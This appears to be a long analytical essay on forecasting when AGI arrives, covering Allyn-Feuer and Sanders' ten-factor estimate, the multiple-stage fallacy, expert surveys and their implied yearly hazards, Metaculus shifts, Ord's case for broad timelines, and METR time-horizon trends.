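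The evidence therefore suggests that AGI requires one large cluster of abilities, which have improved together, and perhaps also skill at messy work, which the benchmarks miss. If both requirements are unmet and independent, Davidson's table gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. If the cluster is already complete, or if skill at messy work is about equally hard and arrives with it, the chance is 20%. To justify an estimate of 0.2%, a forecaster would have to name four unmet requirements that don't improve together, and the abilities measured so far are poor candidates.

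## An estimate of under 1% by 2043, from ten multiplied probabilities

Davidson did not name the requirements for AGI and assumed they were independent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, list ten requirements, estimate a probability for each, and multiply these to get 0.4%. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance at about 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer was a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They had expected a figure below 10%, but not one nearly this low.

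### Ten requirements and a price limit

The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly every economically or strategically valuable task at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI and take it to mean systems already working on a large scale by 1 January 2043, for at most $25 an hour, including training and any robot body. A human-level AI that wrote best-selling books and advised governments would not count if it took too much computing power to run.

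| Requirement | Chance by 2043, given the earlier ones | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | Progress is promising, but driving and radiology proved harder than expected |
| A way to learn faster than humans | 40% | People learn many skills over years of practice, which is hard to simulate |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | Costs must fall about 100,000-fold |
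| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | The price looks achievable, but mass production is far off |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | Factories and power plants take years to build |
| No delay from regulation | 70% | Governments may fear unemployment and threats to national security |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Early AGI may advise people to slow down |
| No delay from war | 70% | A war over Taiwan would cut off most advanced chips |
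| No delay from pandemics | 90% | Natural and engineered pandemics each carry a 5% risk |
| No delay from a depression | 95% | A depression has a 10% chance, and half would cause a delay |

The product is 0.40%. The five technical requirements alone give 1.1%, and the chance of avoiding all five kinds of delay is 38%.

The definition of AGI has a large effect on the estimate. If AGI only has to do cognitive tasks, the requirements for robots, a price limit and mass production no longer apply, and the other seven probabilities multiply to 9%. This figure is rough, because the paper's estimates of the risks of delay are for the harder target.

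The lowest of the ten probabilities, 16%, is for running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, which would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour on the best chips of 2023. They expect computation to become 10 to 100 times cheaper by 2043, so AI would also have to use far less of it than a brain does. They give equal probability to ten levels of use, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain to 100,000 brains, and add up the probabilities of every combination that costs less than $25 an hour. This excludes several combinations that cost exactly $25. Including them would raise the 16% to 26% and the final result to 0.6%.

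The learning requirement is about how long training takes. An AI chef that must taste each soufflé before improving the next can't make a hundred faster than a human can. Many copies could practise at once, but that helps less when each lesson depends on the previous one. If suitable algorithms arrived in 2038, about four years would remain to train AI for nearly every job.

### War, regulation and other shocks as yearly hazards

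Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2043 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past that year at 75%. The chance of such a delay is therefore 30%, and the chance of avoiding one is 70%. If the hazard is constant over the 20 years, it is 1 − 0.7^(1/20), or 1.8% a year. The table gives the same conversion for the other risks and extends each constant hazard to 2100.

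| Cause of delay | Chance of avoiding it until 2043 | Yearly hazard | Chance of avoiding it until 2100 at that hazard | The authors' own figure for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | 1.8% | 25% | 90% |
| AI itself | 90% | 0.5% | 67% | 95% |
| War | 70% | 1.8% | 25% | 90% |
| Pandemics | 90% | 0.5% | 67% | 95% |
| Depression | 95% | 0.3% | 82% | 98% |
| All five | 38% | 4.8% | 2% | 72% |

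The last two columns differ so much because most shocks delay AGI without preventing it. A war in 2030 that set chip production back ten years could make AGI by 2043 impossible but have little effect on the chance of AGI by 2100. A delay matters more when AGI would otherwise arrive close to the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that transformative AGI, if it arrives by 2043, will probably arrive in the last five years, which leaves little time to make up any delay.

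They also use constant hazards to extend other people's forecasts. Six superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a median chance of 14% that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. Applying that risk to three five-year periods in a row gives 36% over fifteen years. But if the forecasters thought the five-year risk was equally likely to be 0% or 28%, the fifteen-year figure would be 31%, for the same reason that uncertainty lowered the long-run totals for AGI.

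Another, weaker extrapolation starts from three yearly polls in which about 8% of international relations experts predicted that China would use force against Taiwan within a year. Treating that share as a yearly probability gives a 71% chance over fifteen years. But the share of experts who expect a war is not the probability of war, since the other 92% may still think one quite possible.

### Do the shocks come separately?

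War, pandemics and depressions can cause one another. For example, an invasion of Taiwan or a pandemic could start a depression. If the dangers overlap, the chance of avoiding them all is higher than if they were independent. With maximum overlap, that chance would rise from 38% to 70%, which is the chance of avoiding the most likely danger. The final estimate would then be 0.7%, so overlap among these dangers can't raise it above 1%.

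The shocks also depend on AI progress. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect progress to make war more likely, because a country that is losing the race may attack before its rival's advantage becomes permanent, and they raise their estimate of the risk accordingly. They also expect more regulation and a greater danger from engineered pandemics, though better medicine should reduce the danger from natural ones.

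Faster progress leaves less time for a delay to occur. If transformative AGI took only ten years, the chance of avoiding all five delays at the same yearly hazards would be 61%, and many delays would still leave time to meet the deadline, so the paper advises readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of these risks substantially. The 38% therefore applies only to someone who already expects a late arrival.

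### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplication itself is sound. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Multiplying the probabilities is valid whether or not the events are independent, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier events, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders intend theirs to be. The dispute is over whether people can estimate such probabilities.

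The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known warning that forecasters often can't estimate conditional probabilities well. His essay *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) discusses a forecast by the election analyst Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to under 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets implied 74%. Jeff Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis that Silver had probably imagined the later stages without revising his beliefs about Trump to reflect the earlier wins.

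People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that this can drive the apparent probability of anything towards zero. Someone who never gives a stage more than 90% can give no more than 35% to an event with ten stages, and no more than 12% if a sceptic divides the same event into twenty. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which a long list of alternative routes can make an event look too likely. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give the event a 65% chance.

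### How a shared cause turns 0.4% into 17%

If ten independent requirements each have a 57.6% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten is 0.576¹⁰, or 0.4%, the same as in the paper.

Now suppose that the requirements have a common cause, such as how fast AI can speed up research. In half of possible worlds conditions are favourable and each requirement has a 90% chance. In the other half each has a 25.2% chance. Every requirement still averages 57.6%, but the chance of meeting all ten is

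½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.252¹⁰ = 17%.

Nearly all of this comes from the favourable worlds. The mathematics is the same as for a mixture of hazards, except that uncertainty here makes the event more likely, because the event happens only if every step succeeds.

A forecaster who conditions correctly will also get 17%. The chance of meeting the first requirement is 57.6%. Meeting it is evidence of a favourable world, so the chance rises to 76% for the second requirement, 85% for the third, 89% for the fourth and almost 90% for each of the rest. A forecaster who used 57.6% for every requirement, which is the correct chance of each one taken alone, would get a total more than forty times too low.

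The example shows the error that comes from using unconditional estimates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that theirs are conditional, so the example doesn't refute them. If their conditional estimates are right, so is the 0.4%. The error would also be smaller with their numbers, because even if all ten were unconditional and overlapped perfectly, the joint chance couldn't exceed the lowest, 16%. They advise readers who think that some requirements are correlated to keep the least likely and set the others to 100%. Doing this for the five technical requirements gives 16% × 38%, or 6%.

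### Did they condition enough?

In the paper, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's mistake and deny repeating it. They point out that their estimate for chips and power would be much lower if they didn't assume a world on its way to transformative AGI. They also deny overlooking other routes, since their steps don't depend on a particular kind of algorithm. To show that the method can produce high numbers, they apply it to 2100. They remove the learning requirement, give most of the others much higher probabilities, and get 41%. This shows that multiplying many probabilities doesn't always give a tiny result, but it can't show that the estimates for 2043 are right.

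For robots, they say that AGI would probably speed up progress, but they base the 60% mainly on the past twenty years of robotics and on Tesla's estimates of price and scale. A world that already had cheap AGI might do much better. If similar corrections halved the chance of failure at each of the ten steps, the total would rise from 0.4% to 12%.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a commenter whom Sanders addresses as Paul argues that many of the steps are not separate requirements, because better algorithms need fewer chips and a more capable AI can manage with worse robots. He compares the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring all five to be above average, which gives 3% instead of the correct 50%. Paul concedes that the running-cost estimate allows more efficient AI to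 make up for more expensive hardware, but his objection applies to trade-offs between that step and the others.

He makes a similar point about war, which he thinks would only delay AI. Sanders replies that the 70% already allows for wars that cause no delay beyond 2043. Paul answers that a list of things that could slow AI down should also include things that could speed it up.

Paul and Sanders agree that they differ mainly on how much AI will speed up its own development. Paul thinks that automated research would bring AGI much closer. Sanders expects real-world experiments to remain slow, and *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* argues that steam engines, electricity and computers all helped improve themselves without a sudden takeoff. In another comment on the paper, one of its authors adds that an AGI can't help build the chips needed for its own training. Only its predecessors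 can, so the forecast can condition only on them. This restriction is fair for the first AGI, but it matters less for the later step of producing enough chips for AI to do a tenth of the world's work, because an expensive AGI could already exist by then.

### A hazard that starts near zero

The two forecasts imply a hazard that rises steeply. Sanders also made a quick guess of 3% by 2053. With that figure included, the average hazard per year is about 0.02% until 2043, 0.3% over the next decade and 1.1% from then until 2100. He expects an S-shaped curve, with almost no chance of success at first and much better chances after there has been time to build factories, train AI and recover from setbacks.

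Twenty years without transformative AGI would lower Davidson's forecast, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would learn almost nothing from that outcome because they already expect it.

### The checkable factors in 2026

Some of the ten factors can already be compared with events. By October 2026, no war had closed Taiwan's chip factories, and no pandemic or depression had stopped AI development. Under the paper's hazards, the chance of avoiding all three until 2043 has risen from 60% to 66%, which raises the total estimate only from 0.40% to 0.44%.

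Chip production has grown faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. In early 2023, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, had data-centre revenue of about $4 billion a quarter. They considered sustained growth of 50% a year an aggressive assumption, and that rate would have brought revenue to about $15 billion a quarter by mid-2026. Nvidia reported $89 billion for the quarter to July 2026. Revenue can grow faster than output when prices rise, and growth may slow, but their 46% probability for chips and power now looks low. Even so, raising it to 100% would only increase the total to 0.9%.

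The learning requirement is still in doubt. Wiblin's July 2026 report that models still struggled with messy real-world work fits the paper's concern about tasks that are hard to simulate.

The running-cost estimate is harder to test before such an AI exists, but Paul offers a partial check. If the paper's figure for the brain were a good guide, matching human vision should take millions of times more computation than anyone has ever used, yet AI already matches people on many measurable visual tasks. Sanders answers that the paper never claimed AI must reproduce the brain's computation, and the 16% estimate does allow for AI that needs far less. Paul's examples are a reason to give that possibility more weight. If running costs, chips and power were all certain to be good enough, the overall estimate would be 5%. It would pass 10% only if another estimate also changed, such as the chance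 of fast learning doubling to 80%.

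## The yearly chances implied by expert surveys and forecasting platforms

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders built their forecast out of ten probabilities. Experts who answer surveys usually give dates instead, such as a year by which they think AGI is 10% likely and another by which they think it is 50% likely. Any two such points imply a yearly chance. If S(a) and S(b) are the survival probabilities in years a and b, the average hazard between them is

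1 − (S(b)/S(a))^(1/(b − a)).

If someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040, the probability that it has not arrived falls from 0.9 to 0.5 over ten years, which implies a constant hazard of 5.7% a year.

### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The third survey, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, drew 2,778 responses in October 2023. Its main question was when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a milestone it calls high-level machine intelligence. This is a harder target than AGI because it includes physical work and limits the cost. A second question was when machines will be able to meet the same standard in every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, whether or not anyone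 uses the machines.

Half the researchers gave the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave probabilities for fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for the question about tasks. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers, then averaged the fitted probabilities for every year. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, calls this average a mixture. The average is the forecast of someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right.

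A gamma curve has a density proportional to t^(k−1) × exp(−t/θ), where k sets the shape and θ the time scale. Dividing the chance of surviving past time t by the density at t gives the inverse of the hazard:

1/h(t) = ∫ (1 + u/t)^(k−1) × exp(−u/θ) du,

with u running from zero to infinity. If k = 1, the first factor is always 1 and the hazard is constant at 1/θ. If k is above 1, that factor shrinks towards 1 as time passes, so the hazard climbs from zero towards 1/θ. If k is below 1, the hazard starts out infinite and falls towards 1/θ.

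A gamma hazard therefore can't rise and then fall, or grow without limit as a Weibull hazard can. It also can't fall to zero, so the curve implies that the event will eventually happen. Some researchers answered that a given probability would never be reached, and Grace and colleagues recorded those answers as 100 million years.

### The yearly chances

The published averages give the following hazards, counting whole years from the date of each survey. The last row comes from a different panel.

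| Forecast | Earlier point | Later point | Hazard up to the earlier point | Hazard between the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, 2016 survey | 10% in 9 years | 50% in 45 years | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| All tasks, 2022 survey | 10% by 2029 | 50% by 2060 | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| All tasks, 2023 survey | 10% by 2027 | 50% by 2047 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| All occupations, 2016 survey | 10% in 20 years | 50% in 122 years | 0.53% | 0.57% |
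| All occupations, 2023 survey | 10% by 2037 | 50% by 2116 | 0.75% | 0.74% |
| AGI, 2026 panel | 40% by 2050 | 80% by 2100 | 2.1% | 2.2% |

The small rise in the 2023 row for tasks may be due to rounding. The first hazard would be 3.0% if the 10% point was three and a half years away instead of four, and 2.3% if it was four and a half. The hazards rise more clearly in the 2016 and 2022 forecasts.

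The fourth survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, gives the 50% years as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Averaged over the years until then, these correspond to yearly chances of 3.8% and 0.9%, up from 2.8% and 0.7% in 2023. A 50% year alone doesn't show whether the hazard rises or falls over that period. Portfolio adds that the survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it recruits.

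The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the 2026 panel's forecasts. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked for the chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. If this happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

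Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. The hazards for the four periods are then 1.7%, 2.6%, 2.7% and 2.0% a year. They rise slightly and then fall, which the table's two nearly equal figures don't show.

Combining medians from separate questions gives only an approximate result. Suppose three experts give AGI a 100%, 80% and 20% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 90%, 50% and 20% chance of arriving by 2050. Their overall chances for 2050 are 90%, 40% and 4%, and the median, 40%, matches the product of the two medians. But if the first and third experts swap their answers to the second question, the overall chances are 20%, 40% and 18%, so the median drops to 20% while the product of the medians stays at 40%. The calculation is safest if the experts who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest.

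The panel's superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, which implies 2.4% a year until then and 2.1% afterwards. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports a much lower forecast from a 2022 survey, in which the median of 33 superforecasters was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, or 1.1% a year. However, they used a different definition of AGI and answered before ChatGPT came out.

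### How the question changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, researchers who named years put a 50% chance of AI being able to do all tasks 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. These answers imply average hazards of 4.0% and 2.0% a year, so the form of the question alone changed the yearly chance by a factor of two. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate and weight the two equally.

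The gap between tasks and occupations is even wider, at nearly 70 years. It is hard to explain, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able, or nearly able, to take over every occupation.

Grace and colleagues suggest several causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, then named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking through particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers will adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

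These differences are a strong reason not to rely heavily on any one hazard. A reader could just as well use the 2.9% from the question about tasks, which gives a 77% chance over fifty years, as the 0.74% from the question about occupations, which gives 31%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) reports that of seven academic works that quoted either result, six quoted only the one about tasks.

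### Why are the hazards so flat?

Researchers' answers suggest that they expect the yearly chance to rise rather than stay constant. Among those who named years for all tasks, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. These answers imply a yearly hazard of 2.1% for the first 5 years, 3.8% from then until year 20, and 5.2% from then until year 50. For all occupations, the median answers were 40, 70 and 100 years, and the hazard over the corresponding periods rises from 0.3% to 1.9% and then to 5.2%.

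These medians come from three separate questions, so they may not match any one person's views. Among the researchers who gave probabilities, the median answers for all tasks were 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40, which imply a yearly hazard that rises from 1.0% to 2.5% and then falls to 1.7%. None of these sets of answers has a constant hazard.

The gamma curve is another possible cause. It has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two of a person's answers exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski found very poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. One researcher had given a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Such errors can occur because the method minimises squared differences in probability. Here the difference is only ten percentage points, although the fitted odds are 777 times too high.

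Adamczewski then replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points. The average hardly changed, and Weibull curves also made little difference. The choice of curve can badly distort one person's view, but it doesn't explain the flat hazards.

Averaging forecasts that disagree about the date pulls the combined hazard down over time, as with any mixture. This can roughly cancel a rise in the individual hazards. For example, suppose three researchers' hazards all grow in proportion to time, with median arrival times of 10, 30 and 90 years. Their average forecast has a hazard of 1.2% a year for the first five years, 3.1% from year 5 to year 20, 2.0% from year 20 to year 50, and 1.6% from year 50 to year 90, although each researcher's own hazard grows eighteenfold between years 5 and 90.

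The 2023 survey shows the same pattern. Adamczewski gives the years in which various averages reach 20%, 50% and 80%, from which the hazards follow:

| Way of combining the 2023 answers | Hazard until 20% | Hazard from 20% to 50% | Hazard from 50% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all tasks | 2.8% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Mean, all occupations | 0.79% | 0.79% | 0.12% |
| Median, both questions together | 0.9% | 1.9% | 3.0% |

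With the mean, the hazard is almost flat up to the 50% point, then falls by half for tasks and by more than five-sixths for occupations. The mean for occupations doesn't reach 80% until 2843. With the median, the hazard more than triples. The comparison is imperfect because the last row also merges the two questions and uses the flexible curves, but Adamczewski found the same contrast for each question separately.

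The individual answers behind these means vary widely. For 2048, the middle half of the combined answers runs from a 1% to a 60% chance. Answers about the full automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100 include one large group near zero and another near 100%. Some of this spread comes from the wording of the questions, and Adamczewski notes that a purist might therefore prefer to call expert opinion unstable.

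Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is better, and the median's forecast may be too narrow given how much researchers disagree. Someone with no idea which researchers to trust can still reasonably use the mean, but its flat hazard isn't evidence that AI researchers believe in a constant yearly chance.

### Does the median stay equally far away?

One test of these forecasts is how their median dates change as years pass without AGI. Under a known constant hazard, the median date moves one year later with each such year. If the hazard is rising, the date moves by less than a year and the median remaining wait gets shorter. In Davidson's calendar-year model with one virtual success, each year without AGI lengthens that wait by a year, so the median date moves two years later.

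In all three cases the date moves later. A year without AGI rules out the earliest dates and leaves the later ones, so the shift isn't a sign of bad forecasting. A forecaster can predict this shift and still be consistent, because they also gave some probability to AGI arriving during the year, in which case there would be no later forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel puts the overall median for AGI at about 2057, 31 years away. (The headline year of 2050 is the median only if AGI arrives before 2100.) If AGI hasn't arrived by 2039, half of the remaining 80% probability falls before 2065, so the median will be 26 years away. If it hasn't arrived by 2050, the median will be about 2080, 30 years away. The panel's figures imply that the median wait will stay close to thirty years for the next quarter of a century, unless the experts learn something new.

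Forecasting platforms update much more often than surveys. On the website Metaculus, volunteers forecast when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive, meaning a single system that passes a short list of tests. This is a much easier milestone than AGI. The median forecast was about 1.6 years away in August 2025, 2.0 in November 2025 and 2.1 in July 2026. With no news except that the AI hadn't arrived, the initial wait of 1.6 years would have become about 0.9 years by July 2026 if the hazard grew in proportion to time, 1.6 years if the hazard was constant, and 2.5 years if the wait grew by a year for every year without arrival.

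The actual 2.1 falls between the predictions of the last two rules, but the timing fits neither rule. The wait grew by 0.4 years in the first three months, but even the last rule would have added only 0.25. Over the next eight months it grew by 0.1, but that rule would have added about 0.7. Something other than the passage of time must have moved the forecasts.

New evidence about AI is the obvious candidate explanation. *a visualization of changing agi timelines 2023 2026*, which tracks the published forecasts of several individuals, found that only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 did. The nearly steady wait on Metaculus from November to July could therefore reflect two opposite effects, with waiting moving the forecast date later and new AI systems moving it earlier. Three readings are too few to separate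 these effects.

A median can also shift just because some forecasters join and others leave. 80,000 Hours points out that Metaculus forecasters seem to be unusually interested in AI. It also criticises the definition in Metaculus's question about full AGI. The definition includes robotics, which may make it harder to satisfy than automating remote work, but it doesn't require an AI to carry out long projects or have original scientific insights.

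Estimates in the AI Impacts surveys moved in the opposite direction. The year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Between the first two surveys the date barely changed, as it would for people with a fixed year in mind. Between 2022 and 2024 the wait shrank by 20 years in little more than two, which the passage of time alone can't explain, because the researchers were reacting to what AI had become able to do.

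A cleaner test would be to ask the same people, in one sitting, for their median today and the median they would expect to hold in 2030 if AGI had not arrived and nothing else had surprised them. This would isolate the effect of waiting, but it relies on people knowing how they would change their minds.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

The sources differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models based on computing power in the 2030s, while the 2023 survey gives 2047. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2026 that people should respond to such disagreements by holding broad timelines, meaning forecasts that spread their probability over decades, rather than by picking a side.

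His first reason is that well-informed people from different fields still disagree after years of debate, and nobody is in a good position to dismiss most of them. He adds that the experts' own forecasts are broad. Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known advocate of short timelines, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for the arrival of AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050.

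Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast into American presidential terms, with 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. If the current term has about three years left, the yearly hazards in the three terms are roughly 10%, 15% and 10%. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. He gives this a 20% chance within five years, 50% by 2038 and 90% within a century. The hazard is 4.4% a year for the first five years, 6.5% for the next seven, and 1.8% on average after that. Both forecasts have hazards that rise and then fall, so a gamma curve could not reproduce either one.

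For planning, Ord cares less about the median than about the chance that a project finishes before transformative AI arrives. If that arrival would make a project worthless, a project that takes n years keeps a share S(n) of its expected value, where S(n) is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived within n years. A book needs about five years to have an effect, so on Ord's forecast it keeps 80% of its value. Founding a research field or completing a PhD also takes years, and he suspects that people working on AI risk undervalue such projects. He still wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival, but he thinks specialists in AI risk already prepare for one, and may even be betting on it.

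One reader who replied to Ord agreed with many of his points but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. The reader gives the full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. The reader also argues that early arrival is more dangerous, that fewer people are working on it now than will be later, and that it is easier to plan for because the world will have changed less. The reader expects work aimed at an early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, but expects work aimed at a late arrival to be less useful if AI comes early.

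The two sides disagree partly about probabilities and partly about how much good the work does. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives within five years, and another helps only if it arrives later. With Ord's 20%, the first project has to do more than four times as much good in its own scenario to be the better choice. With the reader's 50%, it only has to do more good than the second. (The reader's 50% is for the automation of AI research, which could come well before Ord's milestone.)

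Even on Ord's figures, if the first project keeps 30% of its value when AI arrives late, it has to do only about 1.8 times as much good in the early scenario as the second does in the late one. Ord accepts that AI safety work counts for more now, while few people are doing it, and that this sometimes matters more than whether the work is finished in time. He estimates that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

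## Forecasts from the trend in AI task length

Besides surveying people about when AI will reach AGI or some earlier milestone, a forecaster can measure how capable AI is now and extend the trend to the date when it reaches the required level. The best-known measure for this purpose is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task.

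### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first estimates how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent (a language model with tools for acting on a computer) then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. As Zhao writes it, the fitted chance of success on a task of length t is

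1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

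The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, and the human experts start with little background knowledge of the task, like new employees. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

### Doubling times from three to seven months

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, had horizons of around 110 minutes. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

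The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, 8-fold if it doubles every four months, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. The seven-month estimate includes years when progress may have been slower, while the 89-day estimate relies on fewer models over a shorter period, so it isn't obvious which rate to extend.

The level of the trend is uncertain too. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that such measurements are unreliable because the suite has few very long tasks, the human completion times for many of them are guesses, and the best models now solve most of the suite. She cites Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends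 of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling and more than two years at seven.

In January 2026 Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she considered that forecast much too conservative. In November METR added far longer tasks to its suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models reach about a working week on the updated suite, and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, close to the upper figure in Cotra's January forecast.

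The update also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### A yearly chance that rises and then vanishes

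Suppose transformative AI arrives when the time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. From 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable range before November, this takes log₂(2,000/16), or about seven doublings. At four months each, the wait is 2.3 years. At seven months it is 4.1 years, and at twelve months 7.0 years. A forecaster who gives these three rates and a permanent stall a quarter each has the following yearly chances, if the event has not happened earlier:

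| Year | Three possible rates or a stall | Smooth range of rates or a stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0 | 4% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 15% |
| 4 | 0 | 22% |
| 5 | 1/3 | 24% |
| 6 | 0 | 20% |
| 7 | 1/2 | 15% |
| 8 | 0 | 10% |
| 9 | 0 | 6% |
| 10 | 0 | 4% |

The last column keeps the 25% chance of a stall but lets the doubling time take any positive value, with a median of seven months and an 80% chance of lying between four and twelve. It uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the doubling time follows a bell curve. The hazard is close to zero at first, rises steeply, and falls once the arrival dates implied by most of the plausible doubling times have passed without transformative AI.

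The years are strongly dependent because the same growth rate applies to all of them. If year 3 passes without the event, the doubling time can't be four months, and the chance for year 5 rises from 1/4 to 1/3. If year 5 also passes without it, the doubling time can't be seven months either, and the chance for year 7 rises to 1/2. If year 7 does too, only the stall is left. Under Laplace's rule and Davidson's model, by contrast, each year without the event lowers the chance for the next.

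A constant hazard of 18% a year would also give a 75% chance of the event within seven years. But it would give a 33% chance in the first two years, even though the threshold forecast rules out the event in those years, and an 18% chance in year 8 if the event hadn't happened by then.

Forecasters can learn from the trend long before the deadline. After one year the horizon would be 128, 52, 32 or 16 hours, depending on the growth rate. But forecasters couldn't reliably distinguish 128 hours from 32 with a single measurement if its interval were as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6. If the starting horizon is November's 40 hours instead of 16, 1.3 fewer doublings are needed, and the three possible arrivals move to years 2, 4 and 6.

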